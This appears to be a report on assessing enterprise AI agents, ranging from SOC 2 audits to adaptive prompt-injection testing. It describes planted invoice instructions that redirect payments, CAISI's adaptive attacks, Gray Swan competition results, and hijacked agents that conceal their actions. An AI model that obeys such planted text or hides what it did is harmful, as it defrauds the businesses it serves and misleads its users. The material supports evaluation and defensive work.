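Standards themselves can also be flawed, leaving security problems even in organisations that follow them fully. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for what could go wrong in an organisation that obeyed every line of three American standards, which cover federal tax data, payment cards and the electricity grid. They identified 148 issues. Experts at organisations that used the standards assessed 49 of these, confirmed that 36 existed in their own systems, and judged that 10 more could plausibly occur elsewhere. The method assumes that organisations treat a standard as a checklist, which the experts said was common. An organisation that applied the standards more thoughtfully would have avoided some of the problems.

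The most favourable figure comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme covering five basic technical measures, including software updates and access control. In 2024 the government reported that organisations with these controls made 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. A difference that large probably reflects some real protection, since common attacks exploit out-of-date software and weak access controls. But organisations choose whether to seek the certificate, and those that do may be more careful in other ways. The figure also may not apply to SOC 2, because Cyber Essentials prescribes specific measures, whereas a SOC 2 vendor writes its own controls.

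This evidence suggests that certification helps most when it requires specific protections and someone verifies them. The evidence gives buyers little reason to treat a certificate alone as a sign of low risk.

### What an honest certification is worth

A young company preparing for an honest audit may, for the first time, list who has access to customer data, close old accounts or practise restoring a backup. These measures stop many ordinary attacks. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that companies that care about security treat an auditor's findings as an opportunity to improve.

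In an honest report, the vendor's management also signs a statement about its controls, and a licensed firm signs an opinion that the firm's regulator can later question. A buyer who only hears over the phone that a vendor reviews access every quarter has much less to point to if the claim turns out to be untrue.

Certifications also save effort. Without them, a vendor with 500 business customers would have to answer 500 overlapping questionnaires or admit 500 inspection teams. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* notes that financial auditors also rely on SOC reports, especially now that many companies rent their finance systems as online services. KPMG sells these examinations, but its point is still valid because the customers' auditors could hardly each test the same provider from scratch.

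These benefits remain despite the accusations against Delve, but they depend on an auditor doing the work, so a buyer should look into who the auditor was. The Journal of Accountancy advises companies commissioning a report to check the audit firm's size, qualifications and peer review results, and to ask how it will sample evidence. A buyer can ask the vendor about the same things. Vendors have their own reason to care about the answers. According to KPMG's *Beyond checkbox*, a company whose auditor breaches the independence rules ends up with a report nobody trusts.

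### What would remain if every audit were honest

Inventing board minutes, writing conclusions before the evidence arrives, or signing without an examination would be fraud or gross professional failure. Better peer review, auditors chosen by someone other than the vendor, and buyers who read the reports could reduce such misconduct. Haste and fee pressure would still tempt an honest auditor to take the client's word where a test was needed, and the same reforms would help with that too.

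Even with an honest auditor, the vendor would still decide which parts of its system the audit covers and write many of its own controls, and the report would still describe a period that has ended. The gaps that Stevens and colleagues found would also remain, because they are in the standards themselves.

For a company buying an accounts-payable agent, these limits matter more than the risk of fraud. Even if the auditor is scrupulous, the buyer may not learn from a clean report whether a supplier's email could make the agent change a bank account number.

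## What makes a security evaluation independent, and what does it add?

In an independent security evaluation, people outside the vendor attack the product, and the vendor does not control what they report. For example, to find out whether a supplier's email can make an invoice agent change a bank account number, they have to send the agent such emails. Companies already buy several kinds of security testing, but not all of them are independent in this sense.

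### Forms of evaluation

The most common form of independent security evaluation is the penetration test, which many vendors list among their SOC 2 controls. The vendor usually commissions the test, which often lasts one to three weeks, and agrees with the testers which systems they may attack. The testers might start with only the product's web address, with an ordinary customer account, or with the source code. For an invoice agent, they would ideally get a test installation with invented suppliers and the permissions a real customer would grant. The testers report to the vendor, which may show customers a summary.

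A red team starts from an attacker's goal, such as getting a payment sent to an account the attacker controls, and tries any route the agreed scope allows. It might email the agent a false invoice, phone an accounts clerk or steal an administrator's password. The exercise can last weeks or months. Because it also tests whether staff notice, usually only a few managers know about it, and they receive the results. *NCSC Launches Cyber Adversary Testing to Help Build Resilience* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre launched a scheme for this kind of work, Cyber Adversary Simulation, in November 2026. Professional Security describes the scheme as a way to test an operator's systems, people and processes, so it suits a company that uses an agent better than one that sells agents.

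In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays for each valid report. Researchers generally have the same access as any other user, and the programme may run for years. The company receives the reports and normally has a say in when researchers may publish. Because it pays only for flaws, it gets no record of failed attacks, so a year without reports may only mean that nobody looked.

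Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, a licensed laboratory does the evaluation. The vendor writes a security target, which defines the product version, its security functions, the threats they should counter and the assumed conditions of use. The laboratory studies the design documents, tests the functions and tries to defeat them, going deeper at higher assurance levels. A national body reviews the work and issues the certificate. The process often takes many months. The certificate, the security target and a summary report are normally public.

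Buyers still need to read the security target. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a certificate in 2002 against requirements that assumed its users were not hostile. An agent vendor could assume that every incoming invoice is genuine, and the laboratory would then have no reason to test the agent with an invoice containing a planted instruction. In 2025 Britain announced a separate scheme, Cyber Resilience Test Facilities, in which approved laboratories audit vendors' products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Launches New Cybersecurity Assessment Initiatives to Drive Secure by Design*.

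In public comparative testing, an outside organisation runs the same attacks on several vendors' products and publishes the results for each. A comparison of invoice agents, for example, might send the same 200 malicious emails to each one. The vendors supply and configure the products, but the organisation chooses the attacks. SE Labs, a London testing firm, says on its *Our services* page that its standard evaluations take at least eight weeks.

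### Certification and evaluation compared

The table describes the usual case, but Common Criteria and FedRAMP have features of both columns. Each includes attempts to break the product and ends in an official approval.

| | Compliance certification | Independent security evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object examined | A vendor's controls or management process | A product, or one installation of it |
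| Question asked | Does the organisation follow the standard and its own rules? | Can an attacker make the product do something it should not? |
| Adversary | None | Testers who play the attacker |
| Evidence | Interviews, documents and sampled records | Attempted attacks and their effects |
| Shelf life | A past period for SOC 2 Type II; three years for an ISO certificate, with yearly checks | Until the product, its model or its configuration changes materially |
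| Form of result | An opinion or a certificate | A list of findings, ideally with the steps to reproduce each |
| Payer | The vendor | Usually the vendor; sometimes a customer or a grant-giver |
| Reader | Customers, often under a confidentiality agreement | Often only the vendor; the public for comparative tests |

A company buying an agent has reason to want both an audit and adversarial testing. An auditor can check from the records whether the vendor closed the accounts of everyone who left last year and whether it can restore its backups, neither of which two weeks of attacks will establish. But it takes testing to discover that an emailed PDF can redirect a payment, because access reviews will not reveal it. Once testers find such a flaw, the vendor also needs a reliable routine for fixing it, and an auditor can examine that routine.

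### Interpreting a test that finds nothing

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one doesn't prove that there is none. The testers may have run out of time. Their contract may have excluded the mailbox, or the test installation may have lacked permission to edit vendor records. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a model can respond differently to the same input, so testers can also miss a weakness by chance. If a planted instruction has a 1% chance of working on each try, fifty independent tries will all fail about 60% of the time.

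A clean result is therefore informative only if evaluators also report what they tested and how much effort they put in. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators record the version they tested, its important integrations, its operating environment and whatever they left out. For the invoice agent, a good statement might be: "Over ten working days, two testers sent 400 malicious emails to version 3.2, which had permission to edit bank details. None changed a record. We did not test the agent's replies to suppliers."

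The statement would apply to version 3.2 with those permissions. If the vendor replaced the underlying model the following month, or a customer connected the agent to its payment system, someone would need to test it again. Kalkar and colleagues would not automatically apply a finding even to a different customer or workflow.

### Payment, scope, publication and access

An evaluation can be independent in one respect and not in another. A university researcher may take no money from the vendor but have no access to the product's logs, while a hired penetration tester may have full access but be unable to publish any of the findings.

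The vendor usually pays for the evaluation, so testers face the same commercial pressure as auditors. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select. As a remedy, Kalkar and colleagues suggest putting a fund administrator between vendors and evaluators. The administrator would assign evaluators and pay them for completing stages of the work, whatever they conclude. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have leading AI companies pay into a shared fund, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small.

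Evaluators can also have ties to the philanthropies that fund them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, and argues that many of them are closely connected to the AI industry and to a small group of charitable funders. Business customers have a more obvious alternative, which is to share the cost of testing an agent they all use, if their contracts with the vendor allow it.

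The scope of an evaluation can decide its result before testing begins. Kalkar and colleagues want the evaluator to write a plan beforehand stating the question, the version, the intended use and the methods, and to document any later change. That would keep anyone from quietly dropping a test that was going badly. The vendor should still contribute to the plan, since it knows which connections carry the most risk.

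A vendor that controls publication can commission three tests and release only the best one. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, calls for them to keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings and terms. But publishing every detail at once can help attackers before the vendor has fixed the flaw. Kalkar and colleagues propose tiered disclosure, in which the tested company and an oversight body would get the full report, and a business using the product would get the findings relevant to its own system. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations. The tested company could dispute a finding but not suppress it.

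Evaluators can publish only what their access lets them find. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research that found black-box access, in which testers see only inputs and outputs, insufficient for many rigorous audits. Suppose a tester emails a planted instruction to the invoice agent and nothing happens. The model may have ignored the instruction, or it may have tried to obey and been blocked by a permission check. In the second case, the same attack might succeed against a customer with looser permissions. The tester needs the logs to tell the two cases apart.

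A vendor that grants an evaluator access can use its control over that access to influence the evaluation. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Kalkar and colleagues warn that a developer with too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine the assessment or its credibility. They would therefore let evaluators conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company could not get a favourable result by withholding information.

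### The AEF-1 conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum has turned some of these ideas into a standard, AEF-1. The research non-profit Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard sets minimum operating conditions for third-party AI evaluations. Two of the conditions are that the system's provider did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. One item on its checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor.

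Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this question is too narrow because it misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, answered "No" in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic although one of its evaluators was discussing a job there. METR disclosed these talks itself, and Bak-Coleman took the example from its disclosures, but a less forthcoming evaluator could complete the checklist truthfully without mentioning them. The journal PNAS avoids this problem by asking authors about the previous four years.

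Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Most of AEF-1's conditions on independence would work for enterprise products, because a security firm can depend on an agent vendor in the same ways. The main complication is that an enterprise agent has more than one provider. A firm testing Microsoft's Payables Agent could be independent of Microsoft but earn much of its income from OpenAI, whose model the agent uses. It should disclose its ties to both. The AI Evaluator Forum letter goes further and would exclude evaluators that do other significant business with the company they assess. Many security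 firms would struggle to comply, because they sell testing, monitoring and advice to the same clients.

Access is harder to arrange for a working agent than for a model. A model's developer can give an evaluator most of what is needed to test it. With a working agent, as Kalkar and colleagues explain, the developer knows how the model was built, but the company using the agent holds the operating logs and incident records, if anyone has collected them. The evaluator may need agreements with both, as well as with the platform vendor.

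### Levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how thorough an evaluation was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI developers. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
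| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions, queried from outside, and some non-public information | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals, safety documents, sample logs and staff | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models and authority to examine any process | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
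| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit about $1 million or more, though they call these figures very uncertain. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable immediately, and thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 if companies invested heavily.

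A buyer of enterprise agents could use the basic idea of labelling a result with the depth of the work behind it. The paper's warning about configuration drift, meaning later changes to a model's instructions, filters or tools, also applies, as does its point that components can pass their own tests and still be unsafe together. For example, an email reader and a finance tool might each work properly, but a model that connects them lets strangers reach the vendor file.

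The four levels themselves fit enterprise products less well. They measure confidence about an AI developer as a whole, and the higher levels involve tracking its training runs and computing hardware. A vendor that rents its model has no such training runs to inspect. Even a level 3 audit of the model's developer would not show that one customer lets its agent edit bank details.

Researchers disagree about what evaluators should examine. Brundage and colleagues treat the whole company as the most important unit, partly because a company could submit its best-behaved system and leave a riskier one unexamined. Kalkar and colleagues would attach each finding to a defined service in a defined setting, never to a developer or brand in general. The second approach gives a more direct answer to someone choosing an invoice agent, but the first is a useful warning that a vendor with a dozen agents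 may advertise the test of just one.

An assurance scale for enterprise agents would therefore need different criteria. It could distinguish tests run with realistic permissions from tests run on a demonstration account, and attacks written for the product from attacks taken from a standard list. It could also record whether anyone retested the agent after an update.

### MITRE's evaluations of security products

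Vendors do not control the scope or publication of public comparative tests, but the tests still need vendors to take part. That arrangement can be fragile, as MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has learned. MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use, and its ATT&CK Evaluations test products that detect and block intrusions into corporate computers.

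MITRE's testers re-create the steps of a known attacker and record how each product responds. CyberScoop describes two phases. In the first, MITRE tests detection, and vendors may then adjust their products, for example by adding detection rules. In the second, MITRE tests protection with a new set of malicious activities, so a vendor cannot succeed simply by preparing for the attacks it has just seen. MITRE publishes the results without declaring a winner, so vendors can advertise them as they like. Palo Alto Networks, for example, boasted of detecting 100% of techniques in two successive rounds.

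In 2025 MITRE's enterprise test included attacks on cloud systems for the first time and imitated two adversaries, one modelled on the criminal group Scattered Spider. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that participation in the test fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* reported that Microsoft withdrew in June 2025, and that SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks confirmed their withdrawal in September.

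Palo Alto Networks said it was redirecting its engineering and testing resources. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* suggested that some vendors had put their own product work first. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity that MITRE tries to make the test harder every year and sometimes misjudges the balance. A vendor that advertises perfect detection also has little to gain from a harder test, which may have influenced some of these decisions.

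In September 2026 SE Labs announced a rival programme, PIVOT. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, all past participants in MITRE's tests, joined. SE Labs began testing in July and planned to finish in October, with results due in January 2027. Poireault reports that its testers imitate known attackers and follow each attack to its end, so buyers can distinguish a product that stops an attack early from one that notices it but lets the attacker continue. Tests of enterprise agents need the same distinction, because an alert about a planted instruction is of little use if the agent still changes the bank account number.

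SE Labs is letting analysts at Gartner and Forrester check its conclusions against the evidence before publication. But it also sells vendors services ranging from certification to help with product development, so it has commercial reasons to please vendors.

MITRE has promised more dialogue with vendors for its 2026 round while keeping the test rigorous. Dialogue may bring some vendors back, but letting them help shape the test could also make it easier to pass. Organisers of a public test for enterprise agents would face the same trade-off as long as vendors could leave without losing sales. Large customers could change that by requiring participation in their purchasing contracts, or at least by asking absent vendors why they did not take part.

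## How is an agent's resistance to hijacking measured?

To measure resistance to hijacking, testers give an agent an ordinary job, plant an instruction in something it will read while working, and check whether it obeys. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In one government experiment, the same model had a rate of 11% or 81% depending on who had written the attacks, so the rate means little unless testers also explain how they measured it.

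### The parts of a test

Many hijacking tests build on AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging tool Slack and a bank, and gives the agent tools to use in each.

For an accounts-payable agent, a test in this style would start with a legitimate task, such as entering a supplier's PDF invoice. The tester plants an instruction in the PDF, perhaps to put a new bank account number in the vendor file. When the agent finishes, a program compares the vendor file with a copy made before the run, and a separate check determines whether the agent entered the invoice correctly.

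Testers inspect the records because a hijacked agent may report that everything went well. They grade the agent's useful work separately from its resistance to hijacking because an agent can enter an invoice correctly and change an account number in the same run.

An agent that does nothing can't be hijacked, so grading the useful work also shows when a low hijacking rate is misleading. Reflection AI, a developer of openly downloadable models, gives an example in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). On a test based on AgentDojo, the model Nemotron 3 Ultra carried out the attacker's goal in only 1.2% of attacked runs. But it completed only 61% of users' tasks even when nobody attacked it, while most of the other models completed more than 85%.

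Testers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo normally counts any attack that achieves its goal, whatever happens to the user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest on AgentDojo tasks in which the agent also had to complete the user's task for an attack to count. This stricter rule produces a lower success rate from the same attacks, although a misdirected supplier payment harms a company about as much whether or not the agent finishes the user's task.

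### Attacks written for the model under test

The 11% and 81% figures come from an experiment by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking in AgentDojo. Anthropic has replaced that model many times since, so the experiment is now useful for its method rather than its findings about the model.

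CAISI's staff first spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and adding more serious goals for the attacker. The new goals included running a malicious program on the user's computer, stealing the user's files in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often followed the attacker's instructions for each of these goals.

They then worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this particular model. The team developed the attacks on a random sample of the user tasks in the Workspace setting and tested them on Workspace tasks it had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%.

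Some tasks are held back for testing because an attack can be fitted so closely to one task that it fails on others. These attacks were fitted to the model and kept working when the task changed. They also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about a company's installation.

Security researchers call an attack adaptive when someone develops it against the system under test. The 11% correctly measured how the model handled older attacks, on which it had improved considerably over its predecessor. But a developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public, while a real attacker sees the finished product first and then looks for an attack that works on it. This is why the contest paper is titled *The Attacker Moves Second*.

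In that paper's contest, people attacked ten models and five defences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites the contest as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily get past defences whose inventors had reported a 0% attack success rate. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the public testing platform Gray Swan Arena, warns that a good score against non-adaptive attacks can create a false sense of security. The speaker was promoting the platform, but CAISI's result supports the warning.

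Research on jailbreaks, in which the user rather than an outsider tries to make a model break its rules, has found a similar pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three recent Anthropic models and found that most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive, while fixed tricks for disguising a request had almost stopped working.

### Repeated attempts

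A model's responses vary, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. AgentDojo normally tries each attack once, but someone trying to steal a supplier's money can send another email at almost no cost.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which rises quickly with *k* even when *p* is small.

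| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

CAISI tested attacks with five different goals, and single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. When it tried each attack 25 times, at least one attempt succeeded in 80% of cases on average. That figure would have been almost 100% if every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, so a formula that assumes independent attempts does not exactly predict the results of real attacks.

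The most likely explanation is that some goals were much harder than others. As a hypothetical example, if the attacker never achieved one of the five goals but achieved each of the other four in 71% of attempts, the average success rate for a single attempt would be 57%. After 25 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly have achieved those four but still not the fifth, for an average of 80%. Attempts can also be correlated in other ways, for example if the attacker keeps reusing wording that the model has learned to recognise.

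A newer model showed the same flattening in the attack success rate over repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred.

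Applying the formula to the single-attempt figure would thus have overestimated the danger at a hundred attempts, but relying on the single-attempt figure alone would have underestimated it by much more. Testers can avoid both errors by making the repeated attempts and publishing the rate for each number of attempts.

### A public competition

The largest recent body of data on hijacking comes from a competition that Gray Swan organised in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and that CAISI helped to analyse. It concentrated on indirect prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people, competing for $40,000 in prizes, made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest in which over 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks on agents running 22 models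 succeeded.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios for three kinds of agent: those that used business and household tools, those that wrote code, and those that operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario included a conversation already in progress and one place where the participant could insert text, such as the body of an email. A program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios a language model also judged whether the agent's reply hid what had happened, since a user who notices the attack may still be able to undo the action.

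CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked every model at least once. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a hard science test, but the attack success rate against Kimi was only 4.8%. CAISI suggests that such comparisons can help users choose between models.

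The low rates partly reflect how the organisers counted. Participants could watch how an agent responded and submit only their promising attacks for judging. They submitted about 68,000, and 8,648 of those succeeded. That is 13% of submissions but 3% of all attempts, and the published rates use all attempts. The concealment rule lowered the rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of these also met the other criteria. A changed bank account number still harms a business if the agent's reply mentions the change but nobody reads it in time.

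The success rate per attempt is also a poor guide to how many different jobs an attacker can subvert. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found at least one in each of the 37. For every model, successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace with further attempts, so participants had not run out of ideas when the competition ended.

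After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against the weak model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5, so testing a strong model with attacks taken from a weaker one can make it look almost invulnerable. One participant's template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

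When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 measures how often people found a working attack while searching for one. A criminal can search on a private copy of the product, then send the victim a single email with a much higher chance of success.

The competition provides only limited evidence about business products. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which outsiders rarely know. The organisers asked vendors to turn off any filters around the models, and disabled most models' extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is when an attacker can reach it only once in a conversation. But the average includes beginners' failed experiments,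 so a professional with the same information might do better.

The competition was also not fully independent of the developers. Anthropic proposed it and advised on its design, some of its employees co-authored the paper, and its models performed best. However, Gray Swan ran the contest and wrote the report, and participants saw the models under random names, so it would have been hard for them to favor one company.

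### Results from 2026

Reflection AI's November report compares eleven models on its adaptation of AgentDojo. Each model was tested in 949 runs with the same fixed attack, a planted message written to look as if it came from the user. Reflection AI then repeated the test with a short defence prompt, which told the agent to treat everything its tools returned as data and to ignore any instructions there. The table shows six of the models. The figures for completed tasks come from runs without the defence prompt.

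| Model | Attack success, no defence prompt | Attack success, with defence prompt | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 0.3% | 60.8% | 50.1% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 85.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 75.3% | 62.9% |
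| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 83.5% | 51.2% |

The defence prompt helped a great deal, and no model's task completion rate fell by more than about five percentage points when there was no attack. But nobody rewrote the attack to get around the prompt, and Reflection AI says the results do not measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

Reflection AI also hired Gray Swan to attack its own model, Beam, with Shade, a program that adapts its attacks as it goes. Shade made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. For prompt injection and several other kinds of misuse, single attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios. Gray Swan's test used different agent software and tasks from the other test, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of adapting. Still, a buyer who saw only the 3.1% or the 0.3% would think Beam was much safer than a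 buyer who saw both tests would.

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures on hijacking in its system cards, which are a developer's reports on how it tested a model and what it found. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic had broken down hijacking success rates by number of attempts, from 1 to 200, and by whether safeguards were in place, while OpenAI and Google had published neither breakdown.

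Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers failed against the model's browser agent in all 129 scenarios. On a broader Gray Swan benchmark, they succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. TechFeed gives the single-attempt rates as 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

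These are large improvements over the 2025 models. TechFeed adds that the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older one on which Claude models had become nearly perfect. How well the 2.0% predicts a real attacker's success depends on how closely the benchmark's attacks resemble ones written specifically for Opus 5.

### When a test records no successes

The same formula shows how high the true success rate could still be when every trial fails. Statisticians conventionally look for the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time. For 300 independent trials, that rate is almost exactly 1%. A tester who sees no successes can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but cannot rule out a rate slightly under that.

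When no attack succeeds, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. For the 129 browser scenarios, it would be about 2.3% if each were one independent trial. For Kimi K3, which had no successful attacks in Reflection AI's 949 runs, it is about 0.3%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a successful attack.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks that matter. Reflection AI's runs all used one template, so they provide very little evidence about other templates, though a lot about that one. Sending the same ten malicious invoices 30 times each would also produce 300 trials, but they would provide closer to the evidence of ten independent trials. CAISI would not have found the attack that succeeded 81% of the time by running more trials of old attacks.

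Very large samples can mislead in the same way. Dziemian and colleagues report that 4.82% of attempts succeeded against agents that used business and household tools, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because there were so many attempts, but it doesn't account for how much the rate might change with different participants or scenarios.

### What an average conceals

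CAISI's average of 57% covered five goals of very different severity. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger. The others were running a malicious program, giving away a security code, sending phishing emails to the user's contacts, and stealing and deleting the user's largest files before demanding a ransom. The agent ran the malicious program more often than the average, and doing so could enable many further attacks. It stole the files less often, but a company would still worry more about that than about the harmless email.

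Two agents with the same average can therefore pose quite different risks. One might fail only when the attacker wants something trivial, while the other fails when the attacker wants money. Testers can report results for each goal separately and, for a business product, choose goals that correspond to the records the agent can change.

The attacker's resources vary between tests too. An attacker might have one attempt or 200, might know the agent's tools or have to guess them, and might be a program, a hobbyist or a paid specialist. Reflection AI cautions against comparing different models' results on Shade because its developers trained its injection attacks against Claude models. A model that the attacks weren't trained against may look safer than it is.

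Configuration can matter as much as the choice of model. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. It reports that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards, and 1.4% with an improved set. These percentages exclude runs in which the agent never encountered the planted text.

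An agent's resistance also depends on the kind of work it does. Superalign, citing Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that all 200 attempts to hijack the model as a coding agent failed. When the same model operated a desktop computer without safeguards, about 18% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate approached 80% after 200 attempts. With safeguards, that rate still exceeded 50%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the coding result for a product that operates a finance system through a desktop, even though the desktop results are more relevant.

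All these figures also stop applying when the model changes. Digital Applied (2026) reports that on coding tasks with 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has since released newer models than Opus 5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a November system card with its own section on prompt injection. Business products may not use the latest model, and a vendor whose agent still runs on Opus 4.8 cannot rely on the results for Opus 5.

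## What should a test cover when the agent can change business records?

A typical hijacking test plants one instruction, monitors one session and checks for one forbidden action. This test would catch an accounts-payable agent that changes a supplier's bank account number as soon as it reads a malicious invoice. It could miss an agent that makes the change a week later, or one that emails the number to a different supplier. Tests for business software need to cover these failures too, including some that involve no attacker.

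### Failures that a general hijacking test can miss

A write is wrongful if nobody with the authority to request it did so. The wording of a request may not reveal that the write is wrongful. *AgentBoundary* (2026) contains four versions of a task about the same $50,000 invoice. One uses alarming words such as "fabricated" but keeps the work inside a quarantined sandbox. Another uses routine words such as "audit" but asks the agent to alter a real financial record. Testers therefore have to check which record changed.

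An enterprise agent serves many people who are entitled to see different information. A supplier asking about its own invoice should not learn another supplier's prices. A vendor that serves many companies from one platform must also keep each company's records from the others. Comparing the database before and after a run will not reveal a leak, because reading a record leaves it unchanged.

Several permitted steps can together produce a forbidden result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. An instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who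 sees only the last step has no reason to object. Separation of duties fails in the same way if one agent creates a supplier, enters its invoice and releases the payment.

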